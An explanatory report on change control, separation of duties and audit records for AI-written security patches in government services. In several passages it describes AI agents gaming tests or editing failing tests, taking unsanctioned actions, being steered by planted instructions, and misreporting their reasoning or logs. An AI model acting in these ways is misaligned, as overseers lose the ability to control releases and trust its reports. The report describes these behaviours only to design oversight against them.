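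An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the patch. A developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but an example shows the possible effect. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faulty patches. A second reviewer that is just as good but makes unrelated mistakes would catch 16 of the remaining 20. A copy of the first reviewer that misses the same faults would catch none.

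Using a different company's model may reduce this overlap, but two models that were not given the caseworkers' manual can both miss the rule about relatives. Giving the reviewer information the author lacked may therefore help more than changing the model. Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as running a known attack against the patched service, may also help more.

### Should a person approve every low-risk patch?

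A public body could also have reviewers focus on dangerous patches and let low-risk ones through without individual approval. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

Supporters of this idea can argue that reviewers have limited attention, and time they spend on a trivial patch is time they can't spend on one that controls access to people's addresses. Waiting for approval also leaves a known flaw open. If reviewers are already approving small patches unread, their signatures add no safety and only create someone to blame, while suggesting to auditors and the public that a check took place. On this view, it would be more honest to admit that no person reads these patches, and to hold the official who decided this answerable for the results. At the software company, human review fell by 21 percentage points without a rise in the share of changes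 reversed, which offers some support for the argument.

Opponents can reply that somebody has to classify a patch as low-risk before anyone has reviewed it. The letters patch changes only a few lines and passes every test, so a quick classification could easily label it low-risk by mistake. The reversal figures are not very reassuring, because a fake fix causes no complaints, and about a quarter of the top competition team's plausible patches earned no points after inspection. The exempt group is also likely to grow whenever the queue does. Reviewers learn how a service works partly by reading its small changes, so if those are exempt, they may be less able to judge the dangerous ones later.

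The time saved may also be smaller than supporters expect. Suppose 30 of the team's 50 weekly patches are low-risk and each takes five minutes to read. Not reading them frees two and a half of the team's 15 hours, which raises the time for each remaining patch from about 38 minutes to 45. That is useful, but it would not be enough for a team that faces hundreds of patches a week.

There is a good case for exempting a patch from human approval when a failure would be obvious within hours and easy to undo, as with an update to a component that only formats dates on a page. Somebody should still examine a random sample, although finding no faults in 60 out of 1,000 exempt patches would be consistent with about 50 of the 1,000 being faulty. That may be tolerable for date formats, but not for the code that decides who may read a claimant's letters. A person who knows the service should approve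 every patch to that code, however short.

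## Change control for AI-written patches

Change control is the set of rules a public body follows to request, assess, test, approve, release and, if necessary, reverse a change. These rules were developed for human authors, who can explain their work and can write only a limited amount of code each week. Several of the rules work differently when the author is an AI agent.

### Three classes of change

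Organisations commonly sort changes into three classes, so that routine work doesn't have to wait behind risky work.

A pre-approved change, or standard change, belongs to a type that the organisation has assessed once and now allows without a fresh decision. Installing a supplier's monthly updates on office laptops is a typical example. In older guidance that Tenable reprints, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's security standards, even let organisations skip testing for updates as simple as a new list of known viruses.

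Pre-approval relies on the work being much the same each time. A model that fixes the same kind of flaw on two pages may write different code for each, so an approver can infer little about one fix from the success of the other. A public body should therefore base pre-approval of AI-written patches more on the code they touch and the tests they pass than on the kind of flaw they are meant to fix.

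A normal change gets its own assessment, tests, approval and release date. Most patches to a service's own code are normal changes, including the one for the letters page. The developer who adopted the patch, not the model that wrote it, should answer the change board's questions, because a model can give a plausible reason for its code that had nothing to do with how it wrote it.

An emergency change stops an attack or restores a broken service. One or two people on call can approve it within minutes, with a fuller review later. Emergency changes are still subject to change control. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* reproduces an older edition of NIST's rules, which applied change control to emergency changes, including those that fixed flaws.

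If a model can write a patch in minutes, approval becomes the slowest step, and staff are tempted to speed it up by treating every serious finding as an emergency change. A public body can guard against this by counting its emergency changes and setting a date to review each one afterwards. If the review hasn't happened by that date, the service owner should have to roll the patch back or explain in writing why it is staying.

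The agent should not classify its own patch, because a wrong label would remove the checks most likely to expose the mistake.

### The American controls

US federal agencies build their change rules from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Each entry, or control, is a requirement with blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how long to keep records. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* gives the current wording of the three controls that matter most here.

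CM-3, on change control, requires an agency to decide which types of change it controls, then review each proposal, approve or reject it, record the decision and monitor the results. NIST's commentary, reprinted in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, applies these steps to vulnerability fixes and unscheduled changes. A stricter version of the control uses software to block every change until the right people have approved it.

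When AI writes patches, the list of controlled changes needs to be longer. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's financial regulator, warns that an AI system can behave differently after an update to its model, instructions or data. It suggests that financial institutions treat models, tools and agents as controlled assets. A public body could do the same by listing a new model version as a controlled change. Before relying on the new version, staff could run it on flaws they have already fixed and compare its patches with theirs.

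CM-4, on impact analysis, requires an agency to analyze how a change would affect security and privacy before making it. A stricter version requires the agency to do this in a separate test environment and look for "flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice". Malice is harder to rule out when an agent writes the patch, because an outsider may be able to influence the agent through the material it reads, whereas a person who slips harmful code into a patch usually has to be on the team. The analyst should start from the code rather than the agent's summary, since the same material could also have distorted the summary.

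CM-5, on access restrictions, requires an agency to limit who can make changes. NIST's commentary, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5 Access Restrictions For Change*, allows only "qualified and authorized individuals" to start a change. An agent isn't an individual in this sense, so a named person has to authorise what it does. Dual authorisation, an optional extra, requires two parties to consent before a change takes effect. Two copies of one model should not count as two parties. FedRAMP's standard sets of controls don't include dual authorisation, so an agency that wants it for AI-written patches has to ask for it.

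A companion control, SI-2, covers fixing flaws. According to FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, it requires agencies to test updates for side effects before installing them and to install security updates by a deadline they set themselves.

NIST (2025) revised its catalogue of controls that August, after an executive order on cybersecurity, to make patches more reliable. It added three controls: a standard format for recording security events, a root-cause review when an update fails, and the design of systems that keep their critical functions running under attack. NIST left its baselines, the standard sets of controls for agencies, unchanged, so agencies don't have to adopt the additions by default.

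The root-cause review is particularly useful for AI-written patches because recording only that "the AI made a mistake" doesn't identify anything the team can fix. If the letters patch locks out relatives who act for claimants, the team might find that the agent never received the caseworkers' manual and that nobody wrote a test for relatives, both of which it can correct.

### A procedure for one patch

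Suppose an agent has fixed the letters page with a four-line check, but has also tidied the login code and updated two outside components. Even if the additions are all improvements, the reviewer now has 300 lines to read, and if the page breaks, it will be harder to tell which change caused it. The developer should send the patch back and ask for the four lines alone. A public body can enforce this by listing the files the agent may change for each finding and having the pipeline reject changes to any others.

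Someone who has not seen the patch should write its tests, working from the rules of the service. A model that writes both the patch and its tests can get the same rule wrong in both, as in Alberta's case. The tests for the letters page should at least check that the new code refuses a stranger, whom the old code admits, and that it admits the claimant and a relative with authority to act. Another test should try to reach the letters by a different route, in case the patch closed only one.

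Old systems often contain rules that nobody remembers to test. A team can find them by replaying a day's page requests, with personal details replaced, on test copies of the old and new versions. Suppose the team replays 50,000 requests and the two versions respond differently to 400. A correct security patch should change the response only where the old version leaked something. If 390 of the 400 come from relatives reading letters they are entitled to see, the team has found the missing rule before any relative is locked out.

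The impact analysis covers more than the page itself. An agent can quickly trace which other programs use the page, but the service owner has to add what the code doesn't show, for example that caseworkers open the same letters while talking to claimants, or that the annual letters go out on Friday.

The analysis then determines who must approve the patch. A public body might set its risk classes like this:

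| Risk | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | New version of a component that formats dates | Pre-approved, with a person checking a random sample |
| Medium | Patch to the search box on the room-booking site | One independent developer |
| High | Patch to the code that decides who may read a letter | An independent developer who knows the service, and the service owner |
| Highest | Change to how a payment is calculated, or a rebuilt system | The same people, plus the officials responsible for the policy and the law |

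The next step is a staged release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. The size of that share depends on the rarest group the team wants to protect. The faulty payment patch described earlier left 4,000 people unpaid, or 0.2% of the total if the payment run covers 2 million people. A random batch of *n* payments has about a 0.998ⁿ chance of including none of them. That chance is 37% for a batch of 500, so the fault could easily go unnoticed. For a batch of 2,000 it is under 2%, and about four people would miss a payment instead of 4,000.

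Releasing a security patch in stages leaves everyone still on the old version exposed. For the letters page, the team could instead run the new check for an hour without enforcing it and record whom it would have refused. This would reveal the problem with relatives without locking anyone out, but the letters would stay exposed for another hour.

After release, staff should repeat the original attack on the live service with dummy accounts, since users won't report a patch that only appears to work. Staff should also agree beforehand when to roll back the patch, such as when the page rejects more than 1% of requests for ten minutes. Otherwise the people on duty may spend an hour debating whether the numbers are bad enough.

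Rollback needs preparation too. One NIST control calls for keeping earlier versions for rollback, while another, which FedRAMP also lists, calls for removing old versions after an update. An agency can satisfy both by taking the old version off the live machines and storing a copy where operations staff can reach it. But rollback can't recall a payment, or a letter that a stranger has read, and it may fail if the new version has saved records in a format the old one can't read. Rolling back also restores the vulnerability the patch fixed, so the team should have a compensating control ready before the release.

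### When AI rebuilds the whole system

A rebuilt system can appear correct and still apply the law differently. Suppose a regulation gives a supplement to people who are 60 or over on the Monday that starts the benefit week. The old program checks a claimant's age on that Monday, but the rebuilt one checks it on the day of the claim. A woman who turns 60 on Wednesday and claims on Thursday gets the supplement four days early, and the department may later ask for the money back.

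The old program may also be wrong. If it has misapplied the regulation for 20 years, an exact copy continues an unlawful practice, while a corrected version changes what people receive. The officials who answer for the policy, not a developer or a model, should choose between them with legal advice. They may also have to decide whether to repay people.

The evidence for approving a rebuild has to come mainly from running the old and new systems on the same cases. Suppose they disagree on 3,000 of a million past claims. An AI model could sort the 3,000 into perhaps a dozen causes, and officials could then decide which system is right for each cause. This is a good use of AI because officials have less to read but still make the legal decisions.

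Even if the systems agree on every case in a random sample of 3,000, they could still disagree on about 1 in 1,000 cases overall, which would affect 2,000 people in a benefit with 2 million claimants. Staff should therefore deliberately choose cases that test rare rules. Some rules apply only once a year, such as those for an annual increase, so the test cases should cover at least a full year.

Checking that a new program treats everyone correctly could easily take longer than the four or five days some of Alberta's rebuilds took. The province also plans to merge old applications, and two of them may apply different versions of what looks like the same rule. Officials would then have to choose one version, and some people's results would change whichever they chose.

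A department should move people to a rebuilt system in groups and keep the old one ready for use. It should not treat a rebuild as an emergency change, even if the old system has a serious flaw. A compensating control, or taking part of the service offline, gives the department time to compare the two systems properly.

### Standards that a machine can check

Cioran (2026) reports in *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government* that Alberta turned thousands of pages of standards into machine-readable constraints and built them into its release pipelines, so software now does some of the province's checks. Cioran works for Info-Tech, a firm that advises governments on technology, and his account is enthusiastic.

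The province found that most of its newly built applications failed basic standards for accessibility, security and quality, despite its documents and oversight. Staff had to interpret the standards themselves, and inspections came late. A pipeline can instead check every version as soon as it is written.

These invented examples show how rules could become automated checks. A ban on passwords in code can become a scan that stops the build when it finds one. A rule that images need descriptions for blind users can become a check for missing ones. A rule that only entitled people may see personal data can become a constraint that every page must call the department's permission check before it displays a letter. That constraint would have caught the original letters flaw. An agent that broke the constraint would get an error message within seconds and could try again.

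But the page would still pass if the permission check refused relatives, because the constraint establishes only that the page makes the check, not that the check follows the law. Similarly, an image whose description is just the word "image" would pass. Agents may make this problem worse because they can keep revising code until it passes, whether or not the result serves the purpose of the standard.

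Some standards also deliberately leave decisions to officials. Software can only apply a decision that someone has already made about whether a safeguard is "proportionate", or whether a service should get an exception because it would otherwise have to close.

Translating written standards into software constraints also needs control. If the person or model that writes a constraint misreads the standard, every application that uses the pipeline gets the same mistake. A new constraint should therefore go through the normal change process, and the official who owns the written standard should confirm that the constraint matches it. Cioran says that delivery times fell from months to days and that the work became easier to audit. He does not say how many applications now meet the standards, or how many pass the checks and later turn out to be faulty.

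### From three weeks to three days

Careful change control takes time, but officials want patches to go out faster. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in 2026 of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as suppliers use AI to find flaws in their products. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems first and work inwards. He also advised them to switch on automatic updates, use a method such as SSVC to rank what they can't update automatically, and replace systems too old to receive patches.

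Most of this advice concerns suppliers' patches. Automatic updates won't fix the letters page, because the department's own developers have to write that patch.

The same article cited a Reuters report that CISA might cut the average deadline for US agencies from three weeks to three days. Morey Haber, of the security company BeyondTrust, thought few organisations could meet the shorter deadline. He said many still scan for vulnerabilities only weekly, monthly or even quarterly.

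CISA adopted a narrower version in June, in the directive that ranks flaws by four facts. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is dangerous on all four. Agencies must also check whether anyone has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, and FedRAMP set the same date for cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules.

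The proposal was kept for the most dangerous flaws, but many others got more time. It is unclear how often the three-day deadline will apply. CISA's figure of 1% comes from a single agency, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects such deadlines to be frequent. He also doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, describes the timelines as "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

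Past performance partly supports the doubters. CISA officials, citing the telecoms company Verizon, said that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Those figures are not specific to federal agencies, but fixing flaws within three days would be a very large change for most organisations.

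The three-day rule also has little bearing on AI-written patches to a government's own code. The letters flaw can't enter CISA's catalogue, so the rule can never apply to it. A department has to set its own deadline for flaws like this, and can allow time for the tests they need.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 governments had to respond to two flaws in the programming language PHP before they had a patch. About three-quarters of the websites whose language is known use PHP, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password.

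The security company Calif and OpenAI each reported the PHP flaws privately in August, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* says researchers used advanced AI tools to find the flaws, which had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. On 20 October the PHP Foundation announced it would release a fix the following afternoon, according to Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026). Technical details leaked the same day.

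Dutch and Finnish agencies took sites offline before the fix arrived. MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026) lists the Dutch digital identity system DigiD, several Finnish public services and the websites of French prefectures among those affected. The EU's computer emergency team told organisations that couldn't patch immediately to disconnect exposed applications from the internet. PHP's security team warned that other measures would reduce exposure but not make a site safe.

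It is hard to tell how much damage the shutdowns prevented. The internet company Cloudflare saw early attacks, but MercoPress reported the next day that security firms had not confirmed any successful ones. Belgium's foreign ministry closed its sites although the national cyber centre had recorded no attacks there. Closing the sites for a day was still a reasonable precaution because working attack methods were already public.

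Installing the fix was also complicated. Don Smith of the security firm Sophos told the BBC that the immediate challenge was to find every place where PHP runs, because it is often hidden inside other products. Wordfence, which makes a security tool for the website software WordPress, warned that automatic WordPress updates would not install the fix.

Agencies could release this patch quickly with some confidence because PHP's developers had had since August to prepare it, and operating system suppliers had received it in advance. A patch that an agent wrote this morning for one benefits website has had no such preparation, so the speed of the PHP release is a poor guide to how fast a department should release its own AI-written patches.

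### What a week of testing costs

Michael Daniel, a former White House official, told AFP that most businesses used to test patches exhaustively to avoid breaking anything, but no longer have the time. He contrasted a 1% risk that a patch breaks something with an attack that could cost $50 million.

To compare the two, an organisation also needs the chance of an attack. Suppose it is 0.1% for each day that the flaw stays open:

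- Expected loss from one day's delay: 0.1% × $50 million = $50,000
- Expected loss from a week's delay: 7 × $50,000 = $350,000
- Cost of a breakage that would match it: $350,000 ÷ 1% = $35 million

A week of testing that eliminated the 1% risk of a breakage would be worth the delay only if a breakage would cost more than $35 million. If testing halved the risk instead, the threshold would be $70 million.

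Whether a week's delay is justified depends heavily on the daily chance of attack. If somebody publishes a working attack and the chance rises to 2% a day, the delay costs about $6.6 million. If a compensating control stops nine attacks in ten, the cost of the delay falls from the original $350,000 to $35,000, and a breakage costing $3.5 million is enough to justify waiting.

A team can also test for less than a week. Suppose a breakage would cost $20 million, and one day of testing cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4%. That day reduces expected losses from breakage by $120,000 and adds $50,000 in expected losses from attacks. If six more days cut the risk only to 0.2%, they reduce expected breakage losses by another $40,000 but add $300,000 in expected attack losses, so the team should release after one day.

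The team can also take the system offline during testing if a day offline costs less than the expected daily loss from attack. That loss is $50,000 in the original example and $1 million if the daily chance of attack is 2%.

All these calculations depend on whose losses they include. When the faulty payment patch leaves 4,000 people unpaid for three days, the department still pays the same total, only later. Its accounts may show little more than overtime and extra helpline calls. The claimants may miss their rent or go without food, but the department's budget doesn't include those losses. A department that counts only its own losses will therefore release patches too soon.

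Adding the claimants' losses does not always reverse the answer. If each missed payment causes $1,000 of hardship, 4,000 of them add $4 million, still far below $35 million. But if the same fault could stop all 2 million payments, the hardship would be $2 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $20 million, far more than the $350,000 cost of a week's testing. Claimants may also bear much of the harm from an attack, especially if it exposes their addresses, and that is a reason to release the patch sooner.

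Even a complete sum would treat a large loss to one person as equal to small losses spread over many, but a lower average loss does not help a family that loses its home. Claimants did not choose the risk, and the department may have a legal duty to pay them on time. Before releasing a risky patch, the service owner should therefore work out claimants' losses separately and have a way to pay people by hand. Releasing the patch the day after a payment run instead of the day before also helps.

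### What the tool itself may do

The procedure works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that can release code can skip every test and approval, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had taken unsanctioned actions during tests, so written instructions alone are not enough protection, and the system itself has to block actions the agent is not allowed to take.

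Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. When an AI agent writes a patch, neither the developer who instructed it nor a second agent that the same developer controls may approve the patch. The rule should also cover the tests and the pipeline, because an agent that can edit a test it failed can in effect approve its own patch.

An agent that repairs code needs to read the repository, write to its own copy and run tests on a machine with no real data. It does not need to merge changes, alter its own permissions or reach the live system. Keeping passwords to live systems away from the agent, as Western Australia proposes, is not enough, because many pipelines release merged changes automatically, and an agent with permission to merge could release code without those passwords.

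The pipeline itself also needs protection, since one of the flaws the Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported was in an automated workflow. One faulty workflow can affect many patches, so a public body should control changes to its workflows at least as strictly as changes to the services they release.

OSFI suggests giving each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs, and short-lived credentials. When agents share a developer's account, nobody can easily tell afterwards which of them acted. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. The government password that stayed public for 18 months would have been harmless for nearly all of that time if it had expired after an hour. An agent could still misuse its access within that hour, so its permissions have to be narrow as well.

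The best argument for giving an agent more power is that attacks can begin while staff are asleep. If attackers need only minutes, waiting for somebody to wake up could cause serious harm. A public body could let an agent apply a compensating control that people have already tested and approved, such as blocking any account that requests dozens of letters in a minute. Staff can undo this quickly, and it affects few genuine users. New code is much riskier because nobody has tested it, and taking the whole service offline could stop thousands of people from making a claim. For either of those, the agent should wake the person on call.

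## Keeping records that an auditor can use

A year after the department patched the letters page, an auditor asks why the patch locked out relatives who act for claimants. The developer who adopted the patch and the contractor who set up the agent have both left, and the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the department can answer only from its records.

A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct it a year later without asking the people who made it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability similarly for AI agents, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during the work and afterwards.

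Auditors need more than logging, which means recording events as they happen. A department can log millions of events and still not know who approved a patch if nothing links the approval to the patch. Explainability means that someone can give an understandable account of a decision, but the account may be wrong. Reproducibility means that running the same process again gives the same result, but an agent may write a different patch each time, even with the same model and instructions. An audit is still possible without reproducing the patch, because the auditor only needs to know what happened.

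### What ordinary records leave out

Most developers track code changes with a program called Git. Each saved change, or commit, includes an author's name, a date and a short message. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, argue that the controls around commits assume a human author who can answer questions later. An agent can't be questioned after its session ends. The commit doesn't show which model the agent used, what it read or which tools it called. If an outsider planted an instruction in something the agent read, the changed lines may contain no sign of it.

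Commits also leave out mistakes that the agent corrected before committing. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, using transcripts of every session. In 14.3% of the events in which Claude generated code, the program's tests caught a real error before the commit. The commit history showed none of these errors, so an official who judged the agent by its commits alone would think it more reliable than it was. The study covers only one project, and the figure excludes errors that the tests missed.

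Provenance is the record of where code came from and who or what wrote it. Commits often don't show whether AI wrote the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified AI-written commits from account names, email addresses, author names and co-author lines, and found traces of 29 tools. A developer who pastes in AI-written code may leave no such traces. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that only 31% of commits mentioning AI tools explicitly said that AI had generated or helped with the code. Most of the others just named a tool, for example because the change added support for it, so developers weren't necessarily concealing anything.

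Software can also guess which AI agent wrote a piece of code from its style. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), a classifier identified which of five agents had written a pull request, scoring 97.2% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. This could help a public body spot undeclared AI code from a contractor, but it is a poor substitute for a record because the classifier chose among five known agents and a new model may write differently. A public body can record the provenance of its own agents' code when they write it.

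### Who writes the log

The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes the model's requests to its tools and usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

A common safeguard is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed its check in all 28.

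Logs can also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 records, yet those 19 looked complete.

By majority vote, human readers who checked the records carefully flagged only 37% of those the researchers had altered, along with 10% of the unaltered ones. The researchers also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the records with this log worked much better. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The result is strong, although the tasks were small and an attacker might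 alter a log more cleverly than the researchers did.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single log isn't enough. Suppose that in one month an agent releases two approved patches and one unapproved patch, and omits the unapproved one from its log. The log is identical to one from a month with only the two approved patches. An auditor can't tell the two months apart from the log alone, so it can't confirm that every patch was approved in either month. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature covers only the entries that exist.

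Zhao and colleagues would also make organisations state their claims precisely before anyone examines the records. "A person approves every AI-written patch" is too vague to check. An auditable claim specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the department might claim that, under version 3 of its review policy, someone other than the author had approved the exact version of every patch released to the benefits website in March before it was released. The auditor would compare the pipeline's release log with the repository's approval log.

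If the pipeline shows 40 releases and a complete approval log covers 39, the claim is false. If the department has lost a week of the approval log, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the claim is true, and should report the loss as a separate failing. The claim covers all patches because a department with poor provenance records couldn't say which of the 40 an AI wrote. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, and their proof assumes that the second log is accurate.

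### Agentic process evidence

Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that links each agent session to the commit it affected:

1. A collector outside the agent's reach logs each session, including the instructions, replies, tool requests and results.
2. When someone commits the code, the collector signs a statement that names the commit and lists the session logs with their hashes.
3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
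4. Before release, a gate checks the signature and hashes, applies the organisation's rules, and blocks the release if the record is missing or fails.

This would let the auditor start from the letters patch and find the sessions behind it. If a supplier announced that one version of a tool was compromised, the department could also list every commit that version had touched.

The collector can take its information from the harness or intercept the traffic between the agent and the model. A public body should prefer the second option, or use both, because a collector that relies on SWE-agent's own record would miss anything that record leaves out.

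The format requires a named owner but lets the organisation choose whether to name the model. It has no fields for test results, a flaw's rank or the reviewer's time, though these could go in a field for extra data. In the example with human review, the same developer is both owner and reviewer, which breaks separation of duties. A gate could reject such records by comparing the two names.

Other rules, such as a requirement that the agent keep to its task, take judgement to check. Kainan and Hershman suggest that a model could read the session logs and sign a verdict. The signature would show where the verdict came from, but the verdict could still be wrong.

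The proposal is untested, since Kainan and Hershman describe its parts but don't report anyone using them, and their example records are illustrations. Both also work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing programs, and their examples keep the logs in JFrog's registry. The design is still useful as a list of what to ask for.

### AuditCoder

A link from session to commit doesn't show what each part of the code is for. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) presents a system that records this while it writes a program. The system first divides the task into parts and gives each one an identifier, a goal and a contract specifying its inputs and outputs. It then writes the code and assigns every piece to one part. Test results and later repairs carry that part's identifier.

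For the letters page, one part's goal might be "decide whether this person may read this letter". If a test failed there, the system would try to rewrite only that part's code, rerun all its development tests and restore the old version unless the results improved. An auditor could see from the contract whether anyone had mentioned relatives.

Huang and colleagues ran the system on 200 programming problems, and 52 programs failed at first. The system chose a part to repair in 44 of them. Of these, 30 passed tests withheld from the system, and it rolled back the other 14 repairs. On average, 97.25% of the records for the lowest-level parts had an entry in all four required fields: code, contract, source of inputs and checks.

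That figure measures only whether the fields are filled, so a contract that wrongly gave only claimants access would still count as complete. The system labels each check as either a result of running the program or a model's judgement, which an auditor needs to know. In these runs, all the checks on individual parts were model judgements.

The detailed audit covers a single run on short, self-contained problems. Huang and colleagues did not test AuditCoder on large repositories or measure whether its records help reviewers. AuditCoder builds the record as it writes new code, so it may suit rebuilds like Alberta's better than small patches to old programs.

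### A specimen record

The record below is for the faulty letters patch. An entry counts as proof only if the system that wrote it is accurate and neither the agent nor the team that runs the agent controls that system.

| Field | Entry | Written by | Proof or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Lines 88–91 check the login but not whose letter it is | Scanning agent | Claim, which anyone can check against the stored code |
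| Test attack | One dummy claimant opened another's letter, 2 March, 10:14 | Test server | Proof that the attack worked on the test copy |
| Rank | "Attend", because some claimants are in hiding | Service owner, signed in | Proof of which account set the rank; the reason is a claim |
| Model and version | Version requested, and version named in the reply | Gateway between agent and supplier | Proof of the request; the version that ran is the supplier's claim |
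| Instructions | Full text and six files; no caseworkers' manual | Gateway | Proof of what the department sent to the model |
| Tools used | Read six files, changed one, ran the tests three times | Harness and a separate log | Claim in the harness's log; proof where the separate log matches |
| Agent's explanation | "Only the claimant needs access" | Agent | Claim |
| Patch | Four changed lines and their hash | Repository | Proof of what changed |
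| Tests | 212 passed, none failed; no test for relatives | Pipeline | Proof that these tests passed, not that the patch is correct |
| Approvers | Independent developer and service owner, for this hash, 3 March | Repository | Proof that both accounts consented, not that either person understood |
| Time spent | Developer 18 minutes, service owner 4 | Repository | Proof of how long the page was open, not of attention |
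| Release | Same hash, 4 March, 09:00 | Pipeline | Proof |
| Reversal | 4 March, 11:40; relatives locked out | Pipeline (time); operations staff (reason) | Proof of the time; the reason is a claim until someone tests it |

The auditor can see from this record that the model never received the manual and that nobody tested a relative's login. The auditor can also ask why a service owner who knew about relatives approved the patch after four minutes.

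The approval has to refer to the patch's hash, because otherwise someone could change the code after the approver read it. It also has to come from a system that the agent doesn't control. A confirmation in the agent's chat window proves little, because the harness wrote it.

The record should include failed attempts too. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content and then gets human approval. If the record contains only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. Similarly, if an agent tried to edit a failing test before it fixed the code, the record should show that attempt.

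Staff won't fill in thirteen fields by hand for hundreds of patches, so software has to collect most of them. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, tried a similar approach at Idaho National Laboratory, storing agents' session logs alongside code for simulating fusion energy, under quality rules from the nuclear industry. During long sessions the agents failed to follow some written instructions, so Bhave and colleagues recommend an automatic step that attaches the log before each commit. They also found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured the account of how the agent had made its decisions. This is a good reason to keep the original logs, although their experience covers only two pieces of work.

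### What a model's explanation is worth

A model's explanation of its patch is only a claim about how the model produced it. *TRACE* (2026) summarises experiments in which models misreported, in their stated reasoning, what had driven their answers. Some answers stayed the same even after researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupted it.

Explanations can also get the facts wrong. Leith checked what Claude had told its user and found that its statements were accurate 94.3% of the time when it was reporting or verifying a fact, but only 79.4% of the time when it was proposing a design fix. A patch explanation often contains both kinds of statement.

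Agents' pull request descriptions probably reflect the subject of a change better than this suggests. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that they matched the code changes about as closely as human descriptions did, but it judged the match by similarity of meaning. "Stops people from reading other people's letters" is close in meaning to the faulty patch but omits the one thing a reviewer needed to know.

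The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can lead an auditor to the source of a defect. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of four models over 400 coding attempts. Each attempt contained 191 checkable claims on average, and at least 9.6% of the claims were false. False claims appeared in 96.7% of the successful attempts, so a false claim is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. But the researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to particular false claims, and when they corrected such a claim, the agent fixed the related defect in 89% of cases.

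An investigator could do the same for the letters patch if the reasoning were available. Wang and colleagues used publicly released models that anyone can run, because commercial suppliers typically don't reveal the full reasoning. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a partial alternative. The method rebuilds the case for a repair from what the agent found in the repository, without using the patch, so that the patch can't fill gaps in the argument for it. It then checks whether the patch fits that case.

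### Rejected findings and shared authorship

A rejected finding never becomes a commit, so a record built around commits would miss it. This matters because a rejected finding can be a real flaw, like the letters flaw that a man used eight months after it was dismissed. The record for a rejected finding can be short, with the cited lines, the versions of the code and the filter, the reason for the rejection and the name of anyone who checked it. Kainan and Hershman say their format also works for agents that classify, so a dismissal could have its own signed statement. Software can write these statements automatically, and without them staff would have no rejected findings to sample.

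When a person and an agent write a patch together, it is harder to record who wrote what. In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), developers had trouble separating AI-written code from their own after a long session. The simplest remedy is to save the agent's version before a person edits it. The department should store that version with the record, because teams often combine several commits into one when they merge, which can erase the distinction between the agent's code and the person's. Knowing who wrote which code helps explain a mistake but doesn't change who is accountable for it. Bhave and colleagues treat the person directing the work as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote.

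### Logs that help attackers and logs that suppliers hold

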